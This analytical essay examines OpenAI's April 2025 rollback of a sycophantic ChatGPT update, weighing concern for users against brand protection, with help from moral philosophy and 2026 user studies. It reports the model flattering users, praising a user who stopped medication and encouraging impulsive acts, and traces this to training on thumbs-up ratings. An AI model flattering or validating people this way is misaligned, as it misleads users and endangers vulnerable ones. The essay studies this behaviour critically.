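# Why developers withdraw chatbot behavior that users like: telling concern for users from brand protection

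## The withdrawn ChatGPT update and three explanations for its withdrawal

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and within four days it began to undo the change. The new version flattered users, praising poor ideas and encouraging plans that a friend would have questioned. A small group of users had tried it before release and, by OpenAI's measurements, had liked it. The company still withdrew it after a weekend of public complaint. Observers have disagreed ever since about whether OpenAI acted out of concern for users, to protect its name, or because the product had turned out badly.

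Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, though Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out that the word has no consistent definition. People have used it for agreeing with a false claim, praising too much and holding back criticism, and a chatbot that resists one of these may still do another. Sycophancy in the broad sense that fits the April case is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its model had gone beyond flattery by validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions.

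Developers learn what users like from approval signals, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers shown side by side, and retention, the rate at which users return daily or weekly. An A/B test gathers such data by giving different versions of a product to different users and comparing how they respond. OpenAI runs a small A/B test on each promising model after its other checks. None of these signals measures whether an answer helped the user, and users can like answers that don't help them. WYSU (2026) reported on an experiment in which people preferred an AI that affirmed them, though it left them less willing to apologize or repair a quarrel.

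Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI had apparently used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to judge its models but not to train them. To make a chatbot, a company takes a model that has learned from a large body of text, trains it further on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI combines several scores, or reward signals, each with its own weight, and in April it added one based on users' thumbs ratings. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict whether a user would click up or down, so that it could score answers no user had seen. Such a model usually learns from pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, but this one would have had to learn from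 single clicks. Agreeable answers easily earn a predicted thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

### The public record, 24 April to 2 May 2025

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 25 April gave users little warning. They listed better handling of memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to how the model responded. That day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded on the social network X that the model "glazes too much", slang for lavish praise, and promised a fix (PC Gamer, 2025).

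Over the weekend users posted examples. One had told the model that they felt like a god and a prophet and received warm encouragement, according to Nolan (2025) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes worse cases. When one user reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. These are anecdotes, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell how common such replies were among ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

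The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that by 28 April Altman was calling the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", while insisting that parts of it were very good. He blamed "the last couple" of updates, but OpenAI withdrew only the latest one, which returned users to a version he may also have been blaming.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's messages. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published what he said were the old and new versions, which Goldman (2025) reproduced in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. The old version told the model to match the user's "vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Editing a prompt is quick but does not change the trained model. The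 full rollback to the previous model started on Monday 28 April and took about a day.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, gave far more detail, including the new reward signal, the favorable A/B test and the doubts of some internal testers. Much of what outsiders knew that spring about events inside the company came from that second post, so OpenAI is the main source of evidence about its own conduct.

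### Three explanations

OpenAI describes the withdrawal as stewardship, meaning protecting users' interests even when this harms the developer's own. In the May post, OpenAI linked the flawed behavior to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky conduct, and accepted responsibility for interpreting user feedback correctly. It also promised to block future launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests looked good. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, the company proposed testing its work by asking whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support.

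The best evidence for this reading is that even before the scandal, OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, told them not to flatter, on the ground that the assistant exists to help the user. So the company did not invent the principle in late April to justify the withdrawal. But it had never built a pre-launch test for sycophancy, which suggests that the principle had little influence on the process that approved the update. Another difficulty is that OpenAI argued in its August post that its goals and its users' goals are aligned, since people whom ChatGPT really helps will come back and subscribe. If that is true, withdrawing a harmful update was also good business, so it is weak evidence of what the company would give up for its users.

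Skeptics think OpenAI withdrew the update to protect its brand, by limiting harm to its reputation, sales or legal position. Lambert, who disagrees with them, reports that a surprising number of well-respected people in AI thought the change was intentional and that OpenAI reversed it only because of the reaction. The skeptics' strongest argument is that OpenAI left the model in place through the weekend after Altman admitted the flaw on Friday, and began the rollback once complaints had spread. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) mentioned in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that he had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem. But OpenAI says it spent those two days watching usage and feedback, and a company doing that would also have acted on Sunday or Monday, so the timing fits either explanation.

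Esben Kran, who founded the AI safety research firm Apart Research, told VentureBeat that if this had been a case of "oops, they noticed", the same behavior might return in a form the public would miss. Goedecke, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, calls sycophancy largely deliberate, a means to better benchmark scores and higher retention. (A dark pattern is a design that tricks people into doing what they would rather not do.) He thinks people objected to the April model because its flattery was clumsy, and that they would not have noticed smoother flattery. He relies on a remark by Mikhail Parakhin, who recalled that users shown a chatbot's remembered profile of them had objected to its criticisms, and that the "extreme sycophancy" training followed. Parakhin was a former Microsoft executive, so his remark is weak evidence about what OpenAI's staff intended.

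This skeptical reading combines the claim that OpenAI meant to make the model flattering with the claim that it withdrew the model to save face. The two need separate evidence, because OpenAI could have made the model flattering by accident and still withdrawn it to save face, or deliberately sought users' approval and then been sincerely alarmed by the result.

Many ordinary users hold the first claim. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum that OpenAI does not run. The researchers searched it with 73 keywords related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025. Many of these users believed that OpenAI had engineered agreeableness to keep people engaged, attract subscribers and avoid liability. Others traced it to training on human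 ratings, or blamed users for rewarding praise. The study does not report what share of users held the business theory, and people who write about flattery on a forum are hardly representative of ChatGPT's users. One forum user cited the leaked instruction to match the user's tone as proof of intent. The instruction proves that OpenAI wanted a model that adapted to people, but not that it wanted one that misled them. The study does document distrust, which gives a company reputational reasons to correct sycophancy, whatever its other motives.

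The remaining explanation is that OpenAI shipped a bad product, vocal users disliked it, and the company fixed it. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, compared the episode to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that did well in taste tests but provoked a backlash from Coca-Cola's customers. She guessed, in a remark Nolan quoted, that a flattering answer probably wins a side-by-side comparison, but that flattery in every answer becomes unbearable. Willison's second note, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which shares its title with OpenAI's longer account, likened that account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. Lambert attributed the episode to a simple error of training and evaluation, and wrote that the staff who shape model behavior at the leading laboratories were not thinking about retention at all. However, he did not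 name his sources, and the *New York Times* later reported, according to The Decoder, that user return rates had become key measures of success under the head of ChatGPT.

OpenAI also withdraws updates that attract less public attention, which is further evidence for the repair explanation. In June 2025 it rolled back a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. OpenAI gave the reason in two lines of its release notes and mentioned no complaints from the public.

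All three explanations may be partly right. The model irritated some users, endangered others and embarrassed OpenAI, and any one of these might have been enough reason to withdraw the update. The explanations differ on what OpenAI would have done if nobody had complained. If it was acting out of concern for users, it would have withdrawn the update once staff saw the danger, even if users were content. If it was fixing a product that users disliked, it would have waited for signs of dissatisfaction, with or without press coverage. If it was protecting its brand, it could have left the flattery in place as long as it stayed out of the news. The events of April 2025 cannot show which explanation is right, because the complaints, publicity and safety concerns all arose within the same few days.

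### Two decisions, and whether the second was an override

OpenAI made two opposing decisions about the update: to launch it and then to withdraw it. Before the launch, the company's automated evaluations and A/B test looked good, but some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. By OpenAI's account, they had not named sycophancy, and several were more worried about a change in tone and style. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarizes a later *New York Times* report of a sharper conflict: the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but OpenAI gave more weight to data showing that users kept coming back. In both accounts, OpenAI put measured approval ahead of expert judgment, and it has since called the launch "the wrong call".

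The company's second decision was to withdraw the update, despite the test result it had just relied on to launch it. Treating the two decisions as one is misleading. Praising the developer's courage in removing something users liked leaves out that, days earlier, it had launched the update because users liked it. Nor does the launch prove the motive for the withdrawal, since managers who trusted the metric on Thursday may have been sincerely shocked by Sunday.

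Judged by the A/B test, the withdrawal was an override, meaning a decision to remove behavior that aggregated approval signals favor. But that test covered a small number of people before launch, and OpenAI pulled the model after it had reached everyone. If Piper's guess is right, approval fell once people had lived with the flattery, so by then the company was following its users rather than overriding them. OpenAI's first explanation fits this view. In it, the company blamed short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which would replace one measure of approval with a better one. In its second post, the company put more emphasis on its duty to interpret what users tell it, which could require going against their wishes.

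The complaints on X do not settle the matter either. Goedecke, though suspicious of OpenAI, noted that developers on X do not represent most ChatGPT users, and he found it plausible that the average user loved the validation. Later Reddit data give him some support. Noshin and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behavior, while 9.5% expressed serious concern. Some who valued it were isolated or in distress and said it comforted them. If people like them were numerous in April, OpenAI overrode a large, mostly silent group in favor of a vocal one. Thumbs ratings and return rates for the whole user base between 25 and 28 April would show whether this happened, but neither of OpenAI's explanations includes them.

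## Deciding what the motive is supposed to settle

Usage figures from the last days of April 2025 could show whether OpenAI went against most of its users, but not why it withdrew the flattering update. How much the reason matters depends on what a person wants to conclude from it. Someone who asks about it may want to know whether the withdrawal was right, whether the company deserves credit for it, whether it was entitled to decide for hundreds of millions of people, or whether users can trust it next time. People easily confuse these questions. Signs that managers feared bad press don't show that the withdrawal counts for nothing, as a skeptic might conclude, and evidence that staff worried about vulnerable users doesn't show that OpenAI can settle such matters alone, as a defender might.

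A developer's motive hardly affects whether withdrawing the behavior was right, but it almost entirely determines how much credit the developer deserves. It matters for trust because it is one piece of evidence about how the developer will act in the future. It is harder to settle how motive affects legitimacy, meaning a decision-maker's entitlement to decide for others, because that depends on whether a developer is more like a shopkeeper or a trustee.

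### Doing the right thing for a poor reason

In *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts*, Gibbard imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture solely for good publicity. The tyrant does what morality demands, though not for the reasons that demand it, and nobody would say that his bad motive means he should torture the man. In 1930, the philosopher W. D. Ross marked this distinction by using "act" for what a person does, which is right or wrong, and "action" for doing it from a particular motive, which is morally good or bad.

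Gibbard was reviewing a book by the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who defends a similar separation at length. Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, distinguishes whether an act is permissible from what it means, which depends on the agent's reasons for doing it. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, traces this to a difference between deciding and criticizing. A person deciding what to do asks whether the act is permissible, which for Scanlon depends on whether it is allowed by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. A critic asks whether the person considered the right things. When someone selfishly breaks a promise, the act is wrong because they promised, and their selfishness is a further criticism of how they decided. In a paper on the same theme, Scanlon considers killing one person so that his organs can save five. He thinks this is impermissible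 because saving five does not justify an exception to the rule against killing, whereas many people think the intention to kill makes it impermissible.

The OpenAI staff deciding on Sunday 27 April whether to withdraw the new model had to consider how many people it might be harming, whether a new system prompt would be enough, how good the older model was, and what users who liked the new one would lose. Their own motives were not relevant to that decision. If the other considerations justified the withdrawal, it was right even if an email later shows that the staff thought only about press coverage.

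Scanlon's explanation of why motives don't affect permissibility is weaker than his examples. He holds that permissibility applies only to options we can choose between, and that we cannot choose what to see as a reason. A manager can choose to roll back a model but cannot simply decide to be moved by users' distress. Lillehammer objects that the same argument would apply to the means people use, since they pick those by judging which are reasonable. If such judgments leave no room for choice, then nobody chooses their means, and nothing done as a means could be impermissible. The objection damages Scanlon's theory of choice, but his examples of the tyrant and the broken promise do not depend on that theory.

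Lillehammer's other objection, that an intention can be part of the act itself, is harder to answer. Suppose a man truthfully tells your friends, in front of you, that judges eliminated you in the first round of a talent competition, and he does it purely to humiliate you. Anyone who understands that this was a humiliation already knows what was wrong with it. If withdrawing a chatbot were like this, the motive could make it wrong. But a rollback restores the same old model to the same users on the same day, whoever ordered it and why, and it is hard to see that as a humiliation. Paternalism is a more plausible example of an act that depends on its motive.

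Scanlon allows that intentions can affect permissibility indirectly, either because they indicate likely harm or because people can be misled about them. A man may pretend to care about a rich relative's health in order to inherit, or the relative may be generous only because she mistakenly believes that he cares. According to Scanlon, his conduct is wrong because it violates a general requirement not to mislead people about one's intentions or exploit their mistakes about them.

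This matters for what a developer publishes about a withdrawal. If managers acted only to stop bad press but said they had acted out of concern for users, the announcement would be wrong, though the withdrawal would still be right. OpenAI's second post linked flattery with mental health, which is a claim about the model, and its truth doesn't depend on what anyone at the company was thinking. A developer can also mislead by staying silent. A woman may go on confiding in a chatbot because she believes its developer looks after people like her. If the developer knows she believes this, knows it is false and keeps taking her subscription, it is treating her much as the false nephew treats his aunt.

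### Credit, and who could receive it

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even children, because a reputation for honesty is good for trade. Kant thought this conduct was not wrong, since it agrees with duty, but had no moral worth because it came from self-interest. Likewise, a developer that withdrew a harmful model only to protect its brand would give its users a better model but earn no moral praise.

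Kant also doubted that anyone could be sure of having acted from duty. He wrote that even after the most searching self-examination, a hidden impulse of self-love may have been the real cause. If he was right, even a sincere statement from Altman about his own reasons would be weaker evidence than it sounds.

Adam Smith cared less about the shopkeeper's motives. In the chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that AdamSmithWorks reproduces, he observed that people constantly need one another's help but can't expect it from benevolence alone. The butcher, the brewer and the baker provide our dinner "from their regard to their own interest", and that is enough for the person eating it.

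Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* that we can rely on a baker's self-interest for our dinner. That is enough as long as diners can tell good food from bad. In Tobias Smollett's novel *Humphry Clinker*, published five years earlier, a visitor to London complains that people there prefer bread whitened with chalk and alum to wholesome bread. A self-interested baker there would sell the whitened bread. If flattery is like that bread, a self-interested developer has no reason to remove it until something, such as a scandal, makes it bad for business.

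The economist Milton Friedman would have given the credit differently. In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), he argued that a corporate executive is an employee of the owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who gives up profit for a social purpose is spending "someone else's money", and should use his own money and time to meet any duty he feels to the wider world. By this standard, a manager who withdraws a popular model to protect the brand is doing his job, while one who withdraws it out of concern for users, at the owners' expense, is being generous with their money.

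Friedman noticed that companies often describe self-interest as social conscience. A large employer in a small town might improve local amenities to attract staff and reduce theft, then call the spending a social responsibility. He could not get very indignant about this "hypocritical window dressing", since public opinion rewards it, but he admired owners who disdained such tactics as close to fraud. He and Scanlon have little else in common, but both would find more fault with how a brand-protecting company publicly describes itself than with its withdrawal of the product.

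Friedman's argument does not clearly apply to OpenAI. He accepted that when people set up an organization such as a hospital or school to provide a service, its manager should pursue that aim instead of profit. In April 2025, a nonprofit with a charitable mission controlled the company that sold ChatGPT. A manager who gave up revenue to protect users could have argued that the nonprofit wanted this, though investors who had paid for a share of the profits might have disagreed.

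It can also be hard to decide whom to credit. Friedman argued that only people can have responsibilities, and a company's decision passes through many people. Grill (2018), in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, describes hundreds of lawmakers who vote for the same law, some to help the people it restricts, some to help others, and some out of party loyalty or career interest. He calls this the diversity problem. At a chatbot developer, a safety researcher may want a rollback because users are in danger, a press officer because reporters are calling, and a product manager because the model has become tiresome. The company may then have no single motive, and the praise belongs to particular people. Testers who voiced doubts before the launch might deserve more of it than the executives who approved the rollback.

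### Whether a protective motive changes the kind of act

Users who liked the April model have a complaint of their own, which is that OpenAI treated them as unable to judge what was good for them. This is the charge of paternalism, and on the best-known definition it depends on motive. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin proposes that X acts paternalistically toward Y by doing Z when three conditions hold:

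- Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
- X does Z without Y's consent.
- X does Z only because X believes that it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

A developer that withdraws a model solely to protect its brand fails the last condition, so it has not acted paternalistically, however much its users resent the change. So the motive affects what kind of act the withdrawal is. Skeptics may not welcome this, because proof that OpenAI cared only about its reputation would clear it of paternalism. A critic who calls the same withdrawal both a publicity exercise and paternalistic needs another definition, or must be describing different people in the company.

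Even a withdrawal motivated by concern for users may not count as paternalism. Dworkin describes a father who distrusts one child's financial sense and so leaves the money to another child, with instructions to spend it for the first one's benefit. The first child had no legal claim to the inheritance, and Dworkin does not think the father interferes with the child's liberty. ChatGPT's users also had no claim to a particular version, and they could go to a competitor. But some had come to rely on the model for comfort, and the company changed the model's manner overnight without asking them. They lost something, though the interference was much milder than the seat-belt laws and forced treatment that philosophers usually discuss.

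Dworkin wonders whether the word "only" is too strict. A company nearly always has some commercial reason for what it does, and on a strict reading one such reason would make a protective act non-paternalistic. The entry's opening definition is looser. It covers interference that someone either carries out or defends on the ground that it will protect the other person. Under that wording, a company that acts to protect its brand but publicly justifies the act by user safety can still be paternalistic. Grill similarly argues that forcing a person into drug rehabilitation seems paternalistic when the motive is her good, and also when the motive is something else but the justification is her good.

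In *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, Begon compares two philosophers who trace what is wrong with paternalism to the paternalist's low opinion of other people. For one of them, Seana Shiffrin, A is paternalistic when A substitutes her own judgment for B's, believing it to be better, about B's interests or other matters that are legitimately B's to control. A need not aim at B's good. Shiffrin's examples include a person at a conference who interrupts a questioner to put the question more eloquently, and a park ranger who stops a climber for fear that a fall would devastate the climber's spouse.

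Shiffrin's account divides brand-driven withdrawals into two groups. Managers who remove a model because reporters dislike it have passed no judgment on the users. If they remove it because they think users are too foolish to be trusted with a flattering model and the company will get the blame, they are closer to the park ranger, except that they are protecting the company rather than a spouse. Begon notes that few philosophers share Shiffrin's view of these cases. Shiffrin's account also does not say how to determine what is legitimately a person's own to control. A chatbot's tone is hard to classify, for example, because the model belongs to the developer but the conversation is about the user's life.

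Jonathan Quong brings back the protective aim and adds a condition. He defines paternalism as trying to promote someone's welfare, interests or values because of a negative judgment about that person's ability to handle the situation well even with the relevant information. He has in mind failures of reasoning, willpower or emotional control, and does not count blameless ignorance.

So a developer could act entirely out of care and still not be paternalistic in Quong's sense. If it withdraws a model because users cannot know that the model praises everyone, and they take its praise for an honest opinion, it is making a judgment about their information. If it withdraws the model from people who know about the flattery and enjoy it anyway, because it thinks they lack the willpower to stop, it is being paternalistic. The April rollback probably affected both kinds of users.

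On the view Grill favors, paternalism is a property of an interfering act combined with a reason for it. The safety researcher's reason for a rollback may then be paternalistic while the press officer's is not, and Grill would not go on to ask whether the rollback as a whole was paternalistic. He admits that this can make the answer to a simple question very long. His view suits a company better than Dworkin's definition does, because nobody has to work out the combined motive of a whole staff.

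Calling the withdrawal paternalistic also doesn't settle whether it was wrong. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi, 2016) treats paternalism as a powerful objection that a large enough benefit can outweigh, and holds that reasoned persuasion and consent both avoid it. A developer could tell users that a model flatters them and let them choose. That would be useless to someone having a psychotic episode, and even strict opponents of paternalism would allow intervention in such a case. As Begon explains, Joel Feinberg opposed interfering with adults' voluntary choices but would allow others to protect people from the results of choices they make in ignorance or in a disturbed emotional state. This supports withdrawing the model from people in crisis. Withdrawing it from everyone else needs a further argument, such as that the developer could not reliably tell the two groups apart.

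### Entitlement to decide

Philosophers who treat legitimacy as a matter of procedure, consent and accountability think a powerful company can mean well and still make decisions that belong to other people, just as a neighbor who puts your child to bed at a sensible hour, out of real affection, has still made a decision that was yours. Friedman had an early version of this worry. He argued that an executive who pursues social goals with other people's money is in effect taxing them and spending the proceeds, and so becomes an unelected civil servant. In his view, good intentions make this worse, because an executive who sticks to profit at least has the owners' authority.

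Friedman's examples were fighting inflation, pollution and unemployment, which are remote from the product a company sells, but whether a chatbot answers honestly is part of the product. His complaint about unelected officials therefore applies to a developer mainly when the developer shapes what so many people hear that it resembles a public authority. The legal scholar Kate Klonick made that comparison for social media in *The New Governors* (2018), arguing that companies such as Facebook and YouTube govern online speech with little direct accountability to their users. She also found that they moderate speech largely because they need to meet users' expectations. Her concern about accountability would apply even if their motives were nobler.

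Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on algorithmic power, asks what ends a power serves, how its holders exercise it and whether they are the right people to hold it. He argues that good ends are necessary but cannot make up for a bad procedure or the lack of any right to rule. A practical reason to agree is that users cannot inspect a company's motives, so they would have to take its word if sincere concern were enough to entitle it to decide. They can check whether it gave notice, published reasons, offered a choice or let anyone appeal.

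By those standards, OpenAI's entitlement was weak in April 2025, and the launch looks worse than the withdrawal. Users had accepted terms of service that let the company change its product. That is a kind of consent, but hardly informed consent to a personality change that the release notes called subtle. Users had no say in the rollback either, but it returned them to the model they had been using the week before, and OpenAI explained it publicly within days.

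The opposing argument starts with trustees, who control property for someone else's benefit. A trustee who buys trust property for himself breaches his duty even if he pays a fair price, and the beneficiary can ask a court to undo the sale. Courts apply a related rule to company directors. In *Howard Smith v Ampol Petroleum* (1974), the directors of an Australian company had issued new shares to turn its majority shareholders into a minority. The Privy Council in London struck down the share issue, although it accepted that the directors had not acted for personal gain. They had the power to issue shares, but not for that purpose. The same share issue would have been valid if they had made it to raise capital.

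If a developer holds its power over a distressed user's conversations for that user's sake, then it misuses that power when it acts only to protect its image, even if the user happens to benefit. This is a problem for the view that a developer's purpose never affects what it is entitled to do. Good procedure would not fix the misuse, because a company could consult its users, publish its reasons and hear appeals while steering every decision toward its own advantage.

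The argument that OpenAI should act as a trustee for its users is convincing for the part of a chatbot's work that resembles a doctor's, and much less so for the rest. One objection is that nobody made OpenAI a trustee. Its users are customers, and its managers cannot give them undivided loyalty because they already answer to the company and its owners. Yet doctors and lawyers also sell their services, often as employees, and still owe loyalty to patients and clients, who must confide in them and often cannot judge the quality of the work. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to stop taking medication is in a similar position, while a programmer who asks it for a script can run it to see whether it works.

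Supporters of procedure also reply that trust law does not depend on knowing a trustee's intentions. A trustee who has bought trust property cannot save the sale by proving that he meant well, because the rule forbids the conflict of interest whatever he intended. A developer that took the comparison seriously would keep decisions about vulnerable users away from the people responsible for growth, and would keep records that others could examine. But someone who rejected the trustee argument could ask for the same procedural safeguards. The two sides still disagree about cases like the share issue, where everyone had followed the rules and only the purpose was wrong.

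### What motive predicts

Scanlon's remark that intentions have predictive significance is the part of his account that is useful for trust. Someone who broke a promise in order to hurt you may try to hurt you again. Kant's shopkeeper is also predictable, because he will give the right change as long as cheating would lose him customers. Customers who count their change can rely on him, but those who cannot count depend on the others to watch him. Users of a brand-protecting developer are in the same situation, and can expect it to correct the flattery that reporters and researchers are likely to notice.

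Concern for users should also extend to cases that nobody outside the company will ever see. But it doesn't guarantee that users will be protected. OpenAI's written rule against flattery did not stop the April launch, and people who care about users can leave the company or be overruled. Grill cites the legal philosopher Douglas Husak's observation that a law stays in place while the reasons for supporting it change. The same is true of a company's rule against sycophancy, and what its managers felt in one week of 2025 is weak evidence of what their successors will feel.

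People also want to trust developers to do different things. A user who knows that a model is too warm, and likes it that way, may be better off with a commercial developer than with a protective one, which might remove the warmth for her own good. A parent worried about a teenager would probably prefer the protective developer.

### One withdrawal, three motives

A hypothetical developer releases a new model that praises everything, including one user's decision to stop taking medication. The managers read the reports and restore the previous model for everyone the next day. They publish a short notice describing what the model was doing and warning that it could hurt some people, but they don't explain why they acted. In one version, they act out of care for users and would have done the same if no journalist had heard of the problem. In another, they act out of fear of headlines and would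 otherwise have left the model running. In a third, they have both motives, and either would have been enough.

| | Care | Fear of headlines | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the withdrawal right? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the developer deserve credit? | Yes, though it also launched the model | For competence, not for concern | Yes, if it is enough that care would have sufficed alone |
| Was it entitled to decide? | Weakly by procedure; yes as a trustee | Just as weakly by procedure; no as a trustee | Just as weakly by procedure; as a trustee, it depends which purpose was the main one |
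| Can users trust it next time? | Yes, if it also notices the harm | Only where publicity is likely | As with care, with publicity as a second safeguard |

The answers about trust assume that the managers stay in their jobs and keep their motives. They also concern trust that harmful flattery will be removed, so the answers are reversed for a user who wants to keep it.

If the frightened managers had added to their notice that they acted out of love for their users, the top row of the table would stay the same, but the notice would be a lie. Whether the charge of paternalism holds also depends on the motive. If the rollback interfered with users' autonomy at all, it meets Dworkin's three conditions for paternalism only in the version where the managers acted from care alone. Grill would call the caring reason paternalistic wherever it appears, including in the mixed version.

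That mixed version is the hardest to judge, and probably the most common. Grill lists several tests that philosophers have proposed for deciding when an act with several motives counts as benevolent enough to be paternalistic, and they give conflicting results here. The act passes the weakest test, which requires only that benevolence be present, but fails the strictest, which requires that it be the only motive. Under another test, the act counts as benevolent only if the managers needed the benevolent motive to act. They did not, because fear alone was enough, so the act fails this test too. But care alone was also enough, so by the same reasoning the fear was unnecessary.

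In deciding whether the managers deserve credit, it makes more sense to ask whether care would have been enough alone. Writing about Kant in 1979, Richard Henson suggested that there are two kinds of moral praise. One is like a soldier's fitness report, which certifies that the sense of duty was strong enough to produce the act, whatever other motives were present. The other is like a citation for bravery in battle, which a person earns only when duty overcomes a contrary desire. The managers with both motives can earn the first kind of praise but not the second, because on that Monday their fear and their concern for users favored the same decision.

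## Working out which way the incentives pointed

Skeptics about the April withdrawal assume that flattery makes money by keeping users coming back. If that is true, it explains the launch better than the withdrawal. OpenAI would have lost a lot of revenue by giving up the flattery, so skeptics also have to assume that the scandal threatened to cost it even more. If the assumption is false, and people come to dislike heavy flattery after living with it, then OpenAI gave up very little on 28 April, and neither courage nor fear is needed to explain the rollback.

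Experiments from 2026 seem to support both answers.

### Agreement compared with criticism

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots side with their users. They gave 11 widely used models more than 11,000 prompts. Some were ordinary requests for advice, some described harmful or dishonest acts, and 2,000 were posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. They took the writer's side in 51% of the Reddit disputes.

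The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were at fault. In the third, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Those whose chatbot agreed with them felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends than those whose chatbot did not.

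Participants also rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher for quality across the experiments. Where the researchers compared trust in percentage terms, trust in the model's competence was 6 to 8% higher and trust in its integrity was 6 to 9% higher. Participants' stated likelihood of returning with a similar question rose by 13%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because the behavior that causes the harm also brings people back.

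This is good evidence for the skeptics' premise, but the other chatbot in the comparison disapproved of what people had done. The researchers had no neutral version, and they found that people often took neutral replies as quiet agreement. So the experiments show that people prefer support to reproach, but not that they prefer a flatterer to a tactful adviser. The 13% figure also reflects only what people said they intended to do after one exchange, and nobody observed whether they returned.

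Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot. They asked 500 people to discuss a personal problem briefly with three unlabeled chatbots, one that affirmed them, one that challenged them and one that stayed impartial. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The impartial chatbot may have been blander than any real product, since the researchers used a second model to remove validating language from the first model's replies. Even so, the preference for affirmation in personal advice doesn't depend on the alternative being a chatbot that scolds.

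### More agreement than people are used to

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked whether people want a chatbot that is more sycophantic than the ones they already have. About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing savings or estimating a tax bill. They first said which way they were leaning. Then, depending on a random draw, they decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or talked to one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

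The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised favored the participant's leaning, and the extra instruction increased this to 77%. After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one for a later decision. The researchers carried out this choice for a random 1% of participants. The more sycophantic version did slightly worse on every measure. Participants rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and they chose it again 1.5 percentage points less often, against an average of 65%.

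These differences are tiny, and the last one falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The experiment makes it unlikely that people seek out extra flattery, at least for this kind of decision, but it doesn't show that they avoid it. Participants cared much more about which model they were talking to. They chose GPT-5.2 again 5.6 points more often than the older GPT-4o, whichever instructions the model had.

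Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Every model raised more points for the user's leaning than against it, but there had been no significant trend toward more sycophancy since 2024. If developers had found that adding more flattery kept bringing in more users, newer models should be getting steadily more sycophantic. However, the messages were about economic decisions, so the flat trend is weak evidence about how models treat someone who is lonely or losing touch with reality.

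The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments compared different levels of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot endorsed people about as often as leading products do, and they compared it with one that endorsed people much less. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as products on the market, and they compared it with a far more sycophantic one. Participants in both experiments preferred the chatbot near the market's level. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be near users' "bliss point", economists' term for the amount of something beyond which more makes a person worse off.

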